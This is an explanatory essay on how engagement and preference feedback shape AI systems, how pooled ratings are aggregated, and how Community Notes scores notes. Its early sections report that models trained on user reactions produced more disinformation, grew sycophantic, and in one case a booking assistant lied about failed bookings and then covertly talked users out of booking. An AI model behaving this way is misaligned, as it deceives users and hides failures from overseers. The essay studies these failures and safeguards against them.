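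The share of one model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, the largest increase at 189%. The other model's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, so posts could gain popularity without more falsehood. Real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, too little to explain the gain. Most of the improvement probably came from better writing, unless the checks missed subtler exaggeration.

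### Limiting how hard the system trains

Since the harm tends to grow with training pressure, one defence is to stop early. Han and colleagues found no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1, although even the model trained at that weight used "bye" almost three times as often as the original.

By 2026, Meta had become more cautious about such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model for AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct training targets.

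According to the report, users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a system trained on thumbs would learn to answer at length without asking. Users also tend to give it at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common. The share of positive reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model trained to predict these reactions can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply. It can also credit a reply for a good mood that began several messages earlier.

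Meta therefore used the predictions only to help choose among candidate answers for training, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. But careful judgements didn't remove the danger. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When Meta released version 12, the number of people engaging hardly changed, but their engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta then decided to keep win rates measured by the reward model below 65%, and later versions did better.

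That limit is based on one clear failure and three later versions, so another system might need a different limit. Meta was also trying to increase engagement, and its annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The limit helped protect engagement, but the results are not evidence that users got more of what they would want on reflection.

### Rewarding accuracy separately

A developer can also add a reward for accuracy. In the example with A and G, if the assistant trains on approval plus w × A with w at 1, its accuracy ends at 0.71 instead of 0.45. Keeping accuracy at 0.80 requires a w of about 1.7, and this assumes the developer can measure accuracy correctly.

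Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions were also rewarded separately for helpfulness and safety, but they still became less helpful, because a large enough gain in hearts could outweigh a loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, but they didn't test this. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model had before this training, and to apply it, a developer would need to recognise when a user's belief is false.

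Williams and colleagues tried two other safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved scores on public tests but did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used a language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. It stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

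Removing a known bias from the reward may not be enough either. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute the increase to the assistant copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Later ratings and independent review

Ratings can also come after people have seen some results. Waiting for real results is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) has evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of what happens when someone follows it. In the formula for Nora's ratings, this would raise k, the share of the later benefit she takes into account. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users significantly better than training on immediate ones, and satisfaction remained high.

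The method depends on an accurate simulation. If the simulation wrongly predicts that Nora's friend will forgive her without an apology, she may still rate the flattering reply highly. *RLHS* also acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many steps.

Whichever signal developers choose, they also need a check that they keep out of training. For version 12, Meta's check was the prompts from internal testing, and the company now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. OpenAI's check was its expert testers, who cared about how the model behaved as well as whether users liked it. The company released the update despite their unease, because the trial results were more precise than the testers' vague concerns.

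## Whose values does pooled feedback describe?

OpenAI's trial users liked the GPT-4o update, but some of the company's expert testers were uneasy about it, so OpenAI's view depended on whose feedback it trusted. Any pooled score has the same problem because it depends on who answered, what options they had, and the method used to combine their answers.

### Who answers

Suppose 1,000 people buy a kettle. If all of them rated it, 100 would give it five stars, 800 would give it four and 100 would give it one, for an average of 3.8. But people with strong feelings are more likely to leave a review. If 20% of the buyers who love or hate the kettle do so, and only 2% of the others, the shop receives 20 fives, 16 fours and 20 ones. The average drops to about 3.3, and the kettle looks divisive even though 80% of buyers would give it four stars.

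These numbers are invented. Collecting more reviews wouldn't remove the bias. To correct the average, the shop would need to know how likely each kind of buyer was to respond, and it can't learn that from the reviews alone. People's choices about what to buy can also skew the reviews. A novelist's fans buy her new book early, and their reviews may overstate how much other readers would enjoy it.

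Researchers can sometimes measure the gap by getting one answer from people who decline to do more, as the campus study of TikTok and Instagram did. A majority of the Instagram users who were willing to do more preferred a world without the platform, but including those who declined brought the share below half.

AI developers who pay raters don't have to wait for volunteers, but the raters may still be few and unrepresentative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets in which people chose between answers from AI models: Anthropic's from 2022, PRISM from 2024, and the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, released by Meta.

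| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in five countries |

With only 115 raters, one person's preferences, such as a dislike of long answers, affect nearly 1% of the data on average. PRISM reduced this problem and, unlike Anthropic's dataset, recorded who gave each answer. Community Alignment included raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. However, they all came through a data-labelling platform, and balancing them by age, gender and ethnicity doesn't ensure that they resemble other people in their countries in other ways, such as religion or politics.

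### What people can choose from

A broad group of raters can still produce narrow data if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, nobody can express a preference for a religious one.

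To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each request, participants chose among replies selected to express different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 AI models, whose replies in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range or beyond it in the same direction. That figure is approximate because each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, and a score based on so few choices varies partly by chance.

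When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking it to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained to favour a particular value barely changed when trained on the ordinary replies, but beat the original model in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained on the more varied ones. An AI judge made the choices in these training tests, so they show that varied replies make a preference easier to learn. The evidence that people hold such preferences comes from the survey.

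### How adding an option can reverse a ranking

Even if everyone answered and the options were varied, someone would still have to combine the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when the data don't show who made each comparison. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as a rater's income or how she understood the instructions. They proved that the learned scores rank options by *Borda count*, the average rate at which an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any option any score.

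Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

| Reply | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If the developer had collected comparisons of X and Y alone, X would have won by 60 to 40. With Z included, Y has the higher total, so the reward model ranks Y first, even though each person's preferences are the same.

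The reversal happens because the model gives each reply only one score. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual total, so a reply with a higher total must have a higher score. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z. From these scores, the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, but only 40% do. Y's unanimous win over Z raises its score, which also raises its predicted share against X.

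X beats each of the others head to head, so voting theorists call it a *Condorcet winner*. Borda count can rank another option above a Condorcet winner, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. A developer who wants a reply that few people dislike could still reasonably pick Y, because X is the last choice of 40% of raters and Y is nobody's.

Letting the result depend on Z, which nobody ranks first, is harder to justify. The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compared X with Y more than twice as often as they compared either with Z, the reward model would put X first. A developer could therefore change which reply wins by generating or pairing replies differently.

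Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can also gain under Borda count by misreporting what they want. If slightly more than a third of X's supporters claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's total would fall below 1.2 and X would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

If hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every option, preference learning from pooled feedback generally ranks the options by their average value to people. That ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some options than about others.

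### Why comparisons hide how much people care

The paper's main example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Students say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Most of the students using the assistant come from richer families and would rather see something else, so it learns to omit information about the grants.

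Suppose 80% of students would lose 1 unit of well-being by having to read about the grants, and 20% would gain 10. Including the information is then worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

to the average student, but it loses every poll by 80 to 20. Now suppose the poorer students would gain only 2 units each. The average becomes −0.4, so leaving the information out is better, yet the students' answers are exactly the same as before. No method can tell these cases apart from the comparisons, however many it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that comparisons with hidden context can't always recover even the order of the options' average values.

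Ratings on a scale could show that some students care more, but one student's 9 may mean the same as another's 7. Prices have a similar flaw, because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against always deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences. The Pell Grant example is persuasive because we already know why the grants matter to poorer students, and the comparisons don't contain that information.

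A partial remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one. An answer that everyone finds fairly good and an answer that half of raters love and half hate may have the same average, but the second has a much wider range. The researchers tried this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that estimated ranges, and scored each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers.

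This method detects disagreement without any information about the raters. In that test, the disputed answers were harmful, so caution was clearly appropriate. But judging the Pell Grant information by the bottom of its range could be a mistake, because the low scores would come from students who are merely bored by it.

### Do demographic labels explain disagreement?

If the problem is not knowing who answered, one remedy is to record people's age, gender or country and model each group separately. How well this works depends on how much of the disagreement is between these groups rather than within them.

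In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,002 Americans who had rated online comments for toxicity. Their basic model had a separate component for each person, trained on that person's ratings (about 22 on average). They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same sizes.

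The real groups made no significant difference. The model's predictions of women's ratings scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. The paper's title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if women on average found a certain kind of comment more toxic than men did, many women would not.

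However, the test measured what labels add when a model already has a person's own ratings, so labels could still help with someone who hasn't rated anything. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used the same collection of toxicity ratings and found a strong demographic signal, especially for age. The findings are compatible, because Nora's age may help predict her ratings until the platform has twenty of them.

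In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters' socio-demographic labels explain differences in three sets of offensiveness ratings. No single label accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Raters agreed with each other 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

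Group membership can explain a small share of the variation in ratings even when the gap between groups is substantial. Suppose raters are split evenly between two groups, and 62% of one group but only 38% of the other find a comment offensive. Group membership then explains about 6% of the variation. Two members of the same group would disagree 47% of the time, compared with 53% for members of different groups, but a moderator would still want to know about the gap.

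When the gap is smaller, group labels can reveal a real difference between groups without helping to predict an individual's view. Suppose that 50% of one group and 40% of an equally large group find a comment offensive. The best guess about a stranger whose group is unknown is "not offensive", which is right 55% of the time. Learning her group doesn't raise that figure, because "not offensive" is still at least as good a guess for either group. But with 400 ratings from each group, the ten-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

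Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked language models to predict ratings. Adding demographic profiles barely changed how well the models predicted individual ratings. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the profiles brought them closer to the average human rating. With prompts that made the models reason about each rater's background, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

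Some of that improvement may come just from giving varied answers. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is off by 40 points, and almost any mixture of "yes" and "no" would come closer. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled their groups, would help separate this effect from knowledge about the groups.

The influence of a rater's characteristics also depends on the text. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed ratings of harmful language, allowing for some people's tendency to give higher ratings whatever they read. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In one of them, though, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. An average over all comments could hide this difference. The patterns varied between datasets, and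 the statistical method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so the absence of clear effects doesn't show that the characteristics are irrelevant.

### Disagreement about what a post means

People can also disagree because they read the same words differently. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 people judged which values 5,211 social media posts expressed. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it also expressed humility.

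The participants, all American, each rated 30 posts for the same 19 values used in the audits of X. Epstein and colleagues then compared how different people, and different models, ranked the values in each post. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Compared with an individual's own ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
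| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The personal adjustment used each participant's answers to 25 extra questions about how strongly particular posts expressed particular values. The researchers chose these questions because an earlier group had disagreed about them in revealing ways. The adjustment changed predictions most for humility, caring and dependability, the values people disagreed about most.

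The low correlations overstate how much people disagree. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so a small difference in one rating can change the order a great deal, and the researchers advise using the figures only for comparison. Using the trained model instead of another person's ratings raised the correlation by 0.093, and adjusting the model for each person added another 0.040. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from estimating the shared view better, and the rest from learning how each person differs from it.

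The study measured which values people see in posts, which may differ from the values they hold. But for eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If Nora's neighbour values achievement and calls a post about a promotion inspiring, while Nora calls it boastful, a platform could mistake their different readings for different tastes in posts.

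### Groups that software finds

Developers can also skip demographic labels and use software to sort people by the answers they give. The sorting might separate raters who consistently prefer short, blunt replies from those who prefer long, gentle ones. Such a cluster can be useful for prediction without being a social group. The raters who prefer short replies might include busy parents, experts who need no explanation, and people reading on a small screen. They share no cause and might disagree on other subjects.

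Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend checking whether a cluster reappears when the data change slightly, whether it predicts a person's answers to new questions, whether it does so better than a few of that person's earlier answers, and whether people think the cluster's label fits. These checks matter because software set to find three clusters will usually return three, even if people's tastes vary smoothly. A developer who then gives each cluster one vote would let an arbitrary setting affect how much political weight people's views get.

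In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to make clusters easier to interpret. Their method learns a shared measure of how well each action serves each value, and a set of weights for each cluster showing how much its members care about each value. For instance, the members of one cluster might put comfort ahead of achievement while agreeing with everyone else about what counts as comfort.

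The researchers tested the method only in simulated societies. It also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, which may be reasonable in a field such as medicine, where professionals share many definitions. But participants disagreed about humility even after training on the values, which suggests that the assumption would often fail on social media.

### Modelling groups or individuals

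Groups are useful when a platform knows little about each person. Suppose Nora has just joined and has rated two posts. Her own average is very unreliable, so the platform could blend it with the average of some group she belongs to:

estimate = (n × her average + k × the group's average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of posts she has rated and k sets how much the platform trusts the group. If k is 10, her two ratings get 17% of the weight. After 40 ratings, they get 80%. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It uses the group as a starting point and lets her own answers overrule it, though it still treats her as typical of the group at first. If members of the group differ greatly from one another, k should be small.

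Group figures also reveal errors that an overall average hides. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A developer can find such errors only by knowing who belongs to which group, so group labels may be worth collecting for checks even if they never affect what Nora sees.

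The case for modeling people individually is that no single demographic label explains much of the disagreement in these studies. Once a person has given enough answers, a group label adds little and can mislead. Software that treats Nora as a typical woman of 45 may show her things that neither she nor most women of 45 want. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes one way to avoid this, using a reward model that infers a hidden profile for each user and scores responses based on that profile. A person can also correct a wrong guess about herself more easily than a wrong guess about her group.

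Individual models work best when each person can have her own result. Nora and her neighbour can see different feeds, but a rule about which posts to remove applies to both, so someone has to decide how to weigh people against each other. Counting everyone equally on a yes-or-no question lets the richer students remove the Pell Grant information. Giving each group equal weight would help the poorer students, but it would also increase the influence of any group that persuaded the developer to count it as two. A rule that protects whoever stands to lose most would keep the information, if the developer knew how much it mattered to the students who need it.

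## Can raters' politics be separated from the quality of what they rate?

When X attaches a fact-check to a post, every viewer sees the same one, so X can't tailor it to each user's taste. Volunteers write these fact-checks and rate each other's work through a system called Community Notes. If they rate notes highly for embarrassing the other party, X could show millions of people a partisan note. X therefore tries to estimate how good each note is separately from its political appeal.

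Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written by a team from the company, describes how it worked. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note adding context, and other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The note appears under the post only if its score is high enough. Meta has since replaced its outside fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*.

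### How partisan are the ratings?

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the pilot in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Summarizing the evidence from this and another study, Martel (2024) wrote that contributors are more likely to flag posts by political opponents, and more likely to judge a fact-check good if it comes from their own side. Wojcik and colleagues cite the same research as showing that contributors also tend to rate notes written from the opposing perspective and skip those from their own.

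Partisan motives don't necessarily lead to false accusations. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the posts that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag in 86% of cases. Requiring only one to agree is a lenient test, though, and the result covers flags, not ratings of notes. Contributors could be right about nearly every post they flag and still give low ratings to good notes that correct their own side.

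### How the scoring formula works

X's software assumes that

rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's leaning × note's leaning).

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Without data on anyone's party, the software finds the single division among raters that best accounts for who liked which notes, and gives every rater and note a position on it. The last term raises the rating when a rater and a note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the same core formula, so the basic method has lasted.

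To keep a few ratings from producing large estimates, the software also adds a penalty equal to a weight multiplied by the square of each estimate. In the 2022 version, the weight was 0.15 for quality, leniency and the constant, but 0.03 for leanings. The software therefore explains ratings by political leaning as far as it can before attributing them to a note's quality.

Suppose the constant is 0.5, nobody is especially lenient, and raters lean either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Five raters from each side rate a note. If only those on the right find it helpful, a note leaning of about 0.5 fits all ten ratings, and the quality estimate stays at zero. If all ten find it helpful, leaning can't explain the ratings, because any leaning that raises the predicted ratings for one side lowers them for the other. The quality estimate therefore rises above 0.40, the 2022 threshold for showing a note.

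Suppose a note's only ratings come from ten people on the right, who all find it helpful. The note's quality and its leaning would explain these ratings equally well, but the software penalizes leaning less, so it sets the leaning at about 0.4 and the quality at only 0.08. With such a low quality score, the note stays hidden.

The 2022 software then ran a second round. It dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the first round's verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed roughly half of the raters.

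### Did the formula choose better notes?

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not contributors. They showed some of them potentially misleading posts with notes and others posts without notes. People who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful than those from the simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

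The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used this survey to choose among several candidate formulas, and the one that scores best usually does so partly by chance. In a new survey of 15,935 people the following April, the reduction was 26%. That survey included notes that scored too low to appear on Twitter, which may explain part of the drop. The April survey did not test the earlier voting rule, so the evidence that the formula beats simple voting comes from the December survey. In a later experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

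These tests measured whether notes changed people's minds and behaviour, so a persuasive but mistaken note could also have done well. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the formula's notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. That gap could have arisen because the raters leaned left, but it may also be that the posts happened to contain more false claims popular with Republicans.

More recent evaluations have mostly looked at how many notes are displayed and how quickly. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when X also let AI accounts write notes. Human raters scored 18.0% of the AI-written notes highly enough for X to display them, compared with 8.9% of those written by people. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that notes on X appeared too slowly. It adds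 that X responded to such criticism by announcing a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

No one knows a real note's true quality for certain, so Truong, Wu and colleagues simulated raters and notes whose helpfulness they knew in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). The Community Notes algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes.

### Two sets of qualities for the same ratings

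Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone cannot establish which of two notes is better if the notes have different political leanings, even when everyone rates every note and nobody makes random errors.

Their example has two notes and three raters. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1 (left), and Note B has a quality of 0.6 and a leaning of +1 (right). The raters' leanings are −0.5, 0 and 2. Without the leniency and constant terms, each rating is the note's quality plus the product of the note's and the rater's leanings. Ratings are on an open scale, so they can be negative.

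| Rater's leaning | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The rater at 0 is neutral, so her ratings equal the true qualities, and A ranks first. B comes first in the plain averages because the panel leans right.

Suppose an analyst sees only the ratings and decides that the neutral position is 1 on this scale. She subtracts 1 from every rater's leaning, which gives −1.5, −1 and 1. To compensate, she adds each note's leaning to its quality, so A falls to −0.2 and B rises to 1.6. The rater formerly at 2 still gives A a rating of −0.2 + (1 × −1) = −1.2, and the other five ratings also stay the same, but B now looks far better than A.

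If the neutral point moves by g, A's quality becomes 0.8 − g and B's becomes 0.6 + g. The notes tie when g is 0.1, and any larger shift puts B ahead. For any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order without changing any ratings. A method that receives only the ratings must give the same order before and after that shift, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

More ratings don't help, and neither does knowing who gave each one, though that would have helped with the pooled comparisons that produce a Borda ranking. The problem resembles the one with Nora's noisy choices, where reversing both her rewards and her reliability left her behaviour unchanged. Gamba and colleagues show that the full formula allows several other changes that leave every rating the same, such as doubling all the raters' leanings and halving all the notes' leanings. Of all these changes,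 only moving the raters' neutral point can change the order of the notes.

### How the penalty chooses a neutral point

X's software still produces a single ranking because it penalizes large estimates. Among the sets of numbers that fit the ratings equally well, it picks the one with the smallest penalty. The next table shows the sum of the squared estimates for the example, with equal weights on raters' leanings and notes' qualities.

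| Neutral point | Quality of A | Quality of B | Squared leanings of raters | Squared qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.98 | 0.98 | 4.96 |
| 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 3.58 | 1.10 | 4.67 |
| 0.50 (average rater) | 0.30 | 1.10 | 3.50 | 1.30 | 4.80 |
| 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.60 | 4.25 | 2.60 | 6.85 |

The raters' squared leanings are smallest when the neutral point is at their average, 0.5. The squared qualities are smallest near the true neutral point, because moving away from it adds political appeal to the quality estimates and spreads them out. The sum of the two is smallest when the neutral point is in between, at 0.34. This simplified version keeps the scale of the leanings fixed. When Gamba and colleagues let the scale vary as well, the neutral point is about 0.31, which still ranks the worse note first.

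Their general result is

neutral point = average rater's leaning / (1 + k),

where k is a positive number that grows with the weight of the penalty on quality relative to the penalty on raters' leanings. The neutral point therefore always falls between zero and the average rater's leaning, and it equals zero only if the average rater is neutral. At the other extreme, when k is close to zero, the software ranks notes by their plain average rating, as the table's fourth row does with 0.30 and 1.10.

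In simulations with 101 raters and 100 notes, the researchers set the average rater's leaning at 2 and varied the penalties on quality and leanings. When the penalty on quality was a tenth of the penalty on leanings, the formula predicted a neutral point of 1.82, and the simulated estimate based on note quality was 1.69. The prediction and estimate were 0.80 and 0.74 when the penalties were equal, and 0.09 and 0.04 when the penalty on quality was ten times the penalty on leanings.

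A very heavy penalty on quality would separate it from politics only if left-leaning and right-leaning notes were equally good on average. Twitter's original ratio of five to one was a step towards such a penalty. In the example, penalising quality alone would put the neutral point at 0.10, where the two notes tie at 0.70, so the software would treat the real difference between them as political bias. A very heavy penalty also shrinks all the quality estimates towards zero, which makes them little help in deciding whether a note is good enough to show.

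### What the proof assumes

The claim that ratings alone can't settle the order needs only the scoring formula. The claim about where the neutral point lands needs more:

- Ratings follow the formula exactly, with no random error, and the penalty is small.
- Raters disagree along a single political dimension.
- The constant and the raters' leniency are zero, or cancel out on average, and leniency is unrelated to leaning.
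- Notes' leanings and qualities both average zero, and the two are unrelated.

Some of these conditions matter less than others. Adding random error or using yes-or-no ratings barely changed the results in the simulations. The neutral point still followed the average rater when the researchers generated ratings from three other formulas.

A neutral panel did not always recover the best notes, however. Under the original formula, the ten notes that the software ranked highest had 0.7% less total quality than the true top ten when the average rater was neutral, and 21% less when the average leaning was 2 in either direction. In one of the alternatives, raters mark a note down by the square of its distance from their own views, and the loss was 14% even with a neutral average. Expanding the square shows why:

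−(rater − note)² = −rater² + 2 × rater × note − note².

The last part depends only on the note, so the software counts it as low quality. A strongly slanted note loses points even if equal numbers of raters lean each way.

Gamba and colleagues have not tested their result on real Community Notes data, and nobody knows how far X's raters lean on average. They also leave out the real system's filters, which can move that average. One filter removes raters who disagreed with the first round's verdicts. If those verdicts favoured the majority, the filter could remove a larger share of the minority and tilt the second round further. The size of the error on X is unknown, and the proof shows why it can't be worked out from the ratings.

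A different formula may not avoid the problem. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) lets raters differ in how strongly they respond to quality. It relies on what it calls conventions to keep quality and ideology apart, such as a penalty that pulls each rater's response to quality towards 1 and her leaning towards 0. These conventions make the results stable, but an analyst could still move the neutral point without changing any rating, by changing each rater's leaning in proportion to her response to quality.

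### What could serve as an anchor?

The ratings can't supply the neutral point, so X needs an anchor from outside them. A politically balanced panel is the most familiar option and can work well. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which small, balanced groups of ordinary people predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. In the example, adding a rater with a leaning of −1.5 brings the panel's average leaning to zero. She would rate A at 2.3 and B at −0.9, so the plain average ratings of A and B become 0.8 and 0.6, their true qualities.

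But an analyst has to know where the centre is before she can balance a panel around it. The analyst who put the neutral point at 1 would think the panel leaned left and recruit someone far to the right. Her averages would then be −0.2 and 1.6, which would seem to confirm her mistake. Anyone who treats a panel of fifty Democrats and fifty Republicans as balanced assumes that the midpoint between the two parties is neutral on the question at hand, and that politics affects both sides' ratings equally. X can't check the balance by averaging the leanings its software estimates, because the penalty pulls that average towards zero whatever the raters are like. The panel's members should also rate assigned notes, since volunteers who choose their own can bring the imbalance back.

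X could instead include some notes whose accuracy experts have already established. Suppose experts find that A is better than B by 0.2, while the analyst's version has B ahead by 1.8. Moving the neutral point by 1 changes the difference by 2, so she has to move it back by 1, which restores the original qualities. If the experts say only that A is better, she learns just that the neutral point is below 0.1.

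This makes the experts' perspective the standard, as Gamba and colleagues point out, and not everyone accepts it. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought that fact-checkers favour one side. Accuracy is also only part of what the ratings measure. A correct note can be unhelpful because it is rude or hard to follow, so the experts would have to judge the same quality that the raters judge. The test notes should also resemble the other notes. If they cover only simple matters such as dates and statistics, the neutral point they imply may not suit arguments about what a statistic means.

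A third possibility is to measure raters' leanings separately, for example with a questionnaire about party and policy. If it gave the raters in the example scores of −0.5, 0 and 2, we could calculate the true qualities. But politics may still affect the ratings of someone who scores zero on a questionnaire. A person midway between the parties on taxes may have strong views on vaccines. The division that X's software finds may not match party, since it could partly reflect trust in official sources. Raters might also misreport their politics if they knew that their answers affected which notes X displayed.

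Gamba and colleagues also suggest using features of the notes, such as whether they cite sources. That assumes a citation is equally good evidence of quality on both political sides. Once contributors learned that citations counted, they could add irrelevant ones.

Each of these anchors depends on judgement, but they can fail in different ways, so X could compare them. If a balanced panel, a set of expert-checked notes and a questionnaire all gave roughly the same neutral point, a shared error would be less likely, though still possible. If they gave different neutral points, X would at least know which notes' rankings depended on the choice of anchor.

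### Does agreement favour bland notes?

X could depend less on the neutral point by showing only notes that both sides clearly support. Suppose a third note, C, has a quality of 0.5 and no political leaning. Raters at −2 and 2 would both give it 0.5, and its estimated quality would be 0.5 wherever the neutral point lies. The same raters would rate A at 2.8 and −1.2 respectively, so a rule that required support from both sides would choose C, although A is better.

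Critics object that Community Notes can favor a less informative note because it irritates fewer people. For example, a note pointing out that a chart has no date might score higher than one that explains, in words that irritate the right, why the chart's conclusion is false. Columbia Journalism Review argues that such systems fail on divisive topics, because people who disagree about an issue often won't agree that a post about it is misleading. It reports that the vast majority of almost two million notes on X never appeared. Wojcik and colleagues concede that, in an extreme case, the system might identify good notes only on trivial subjects.

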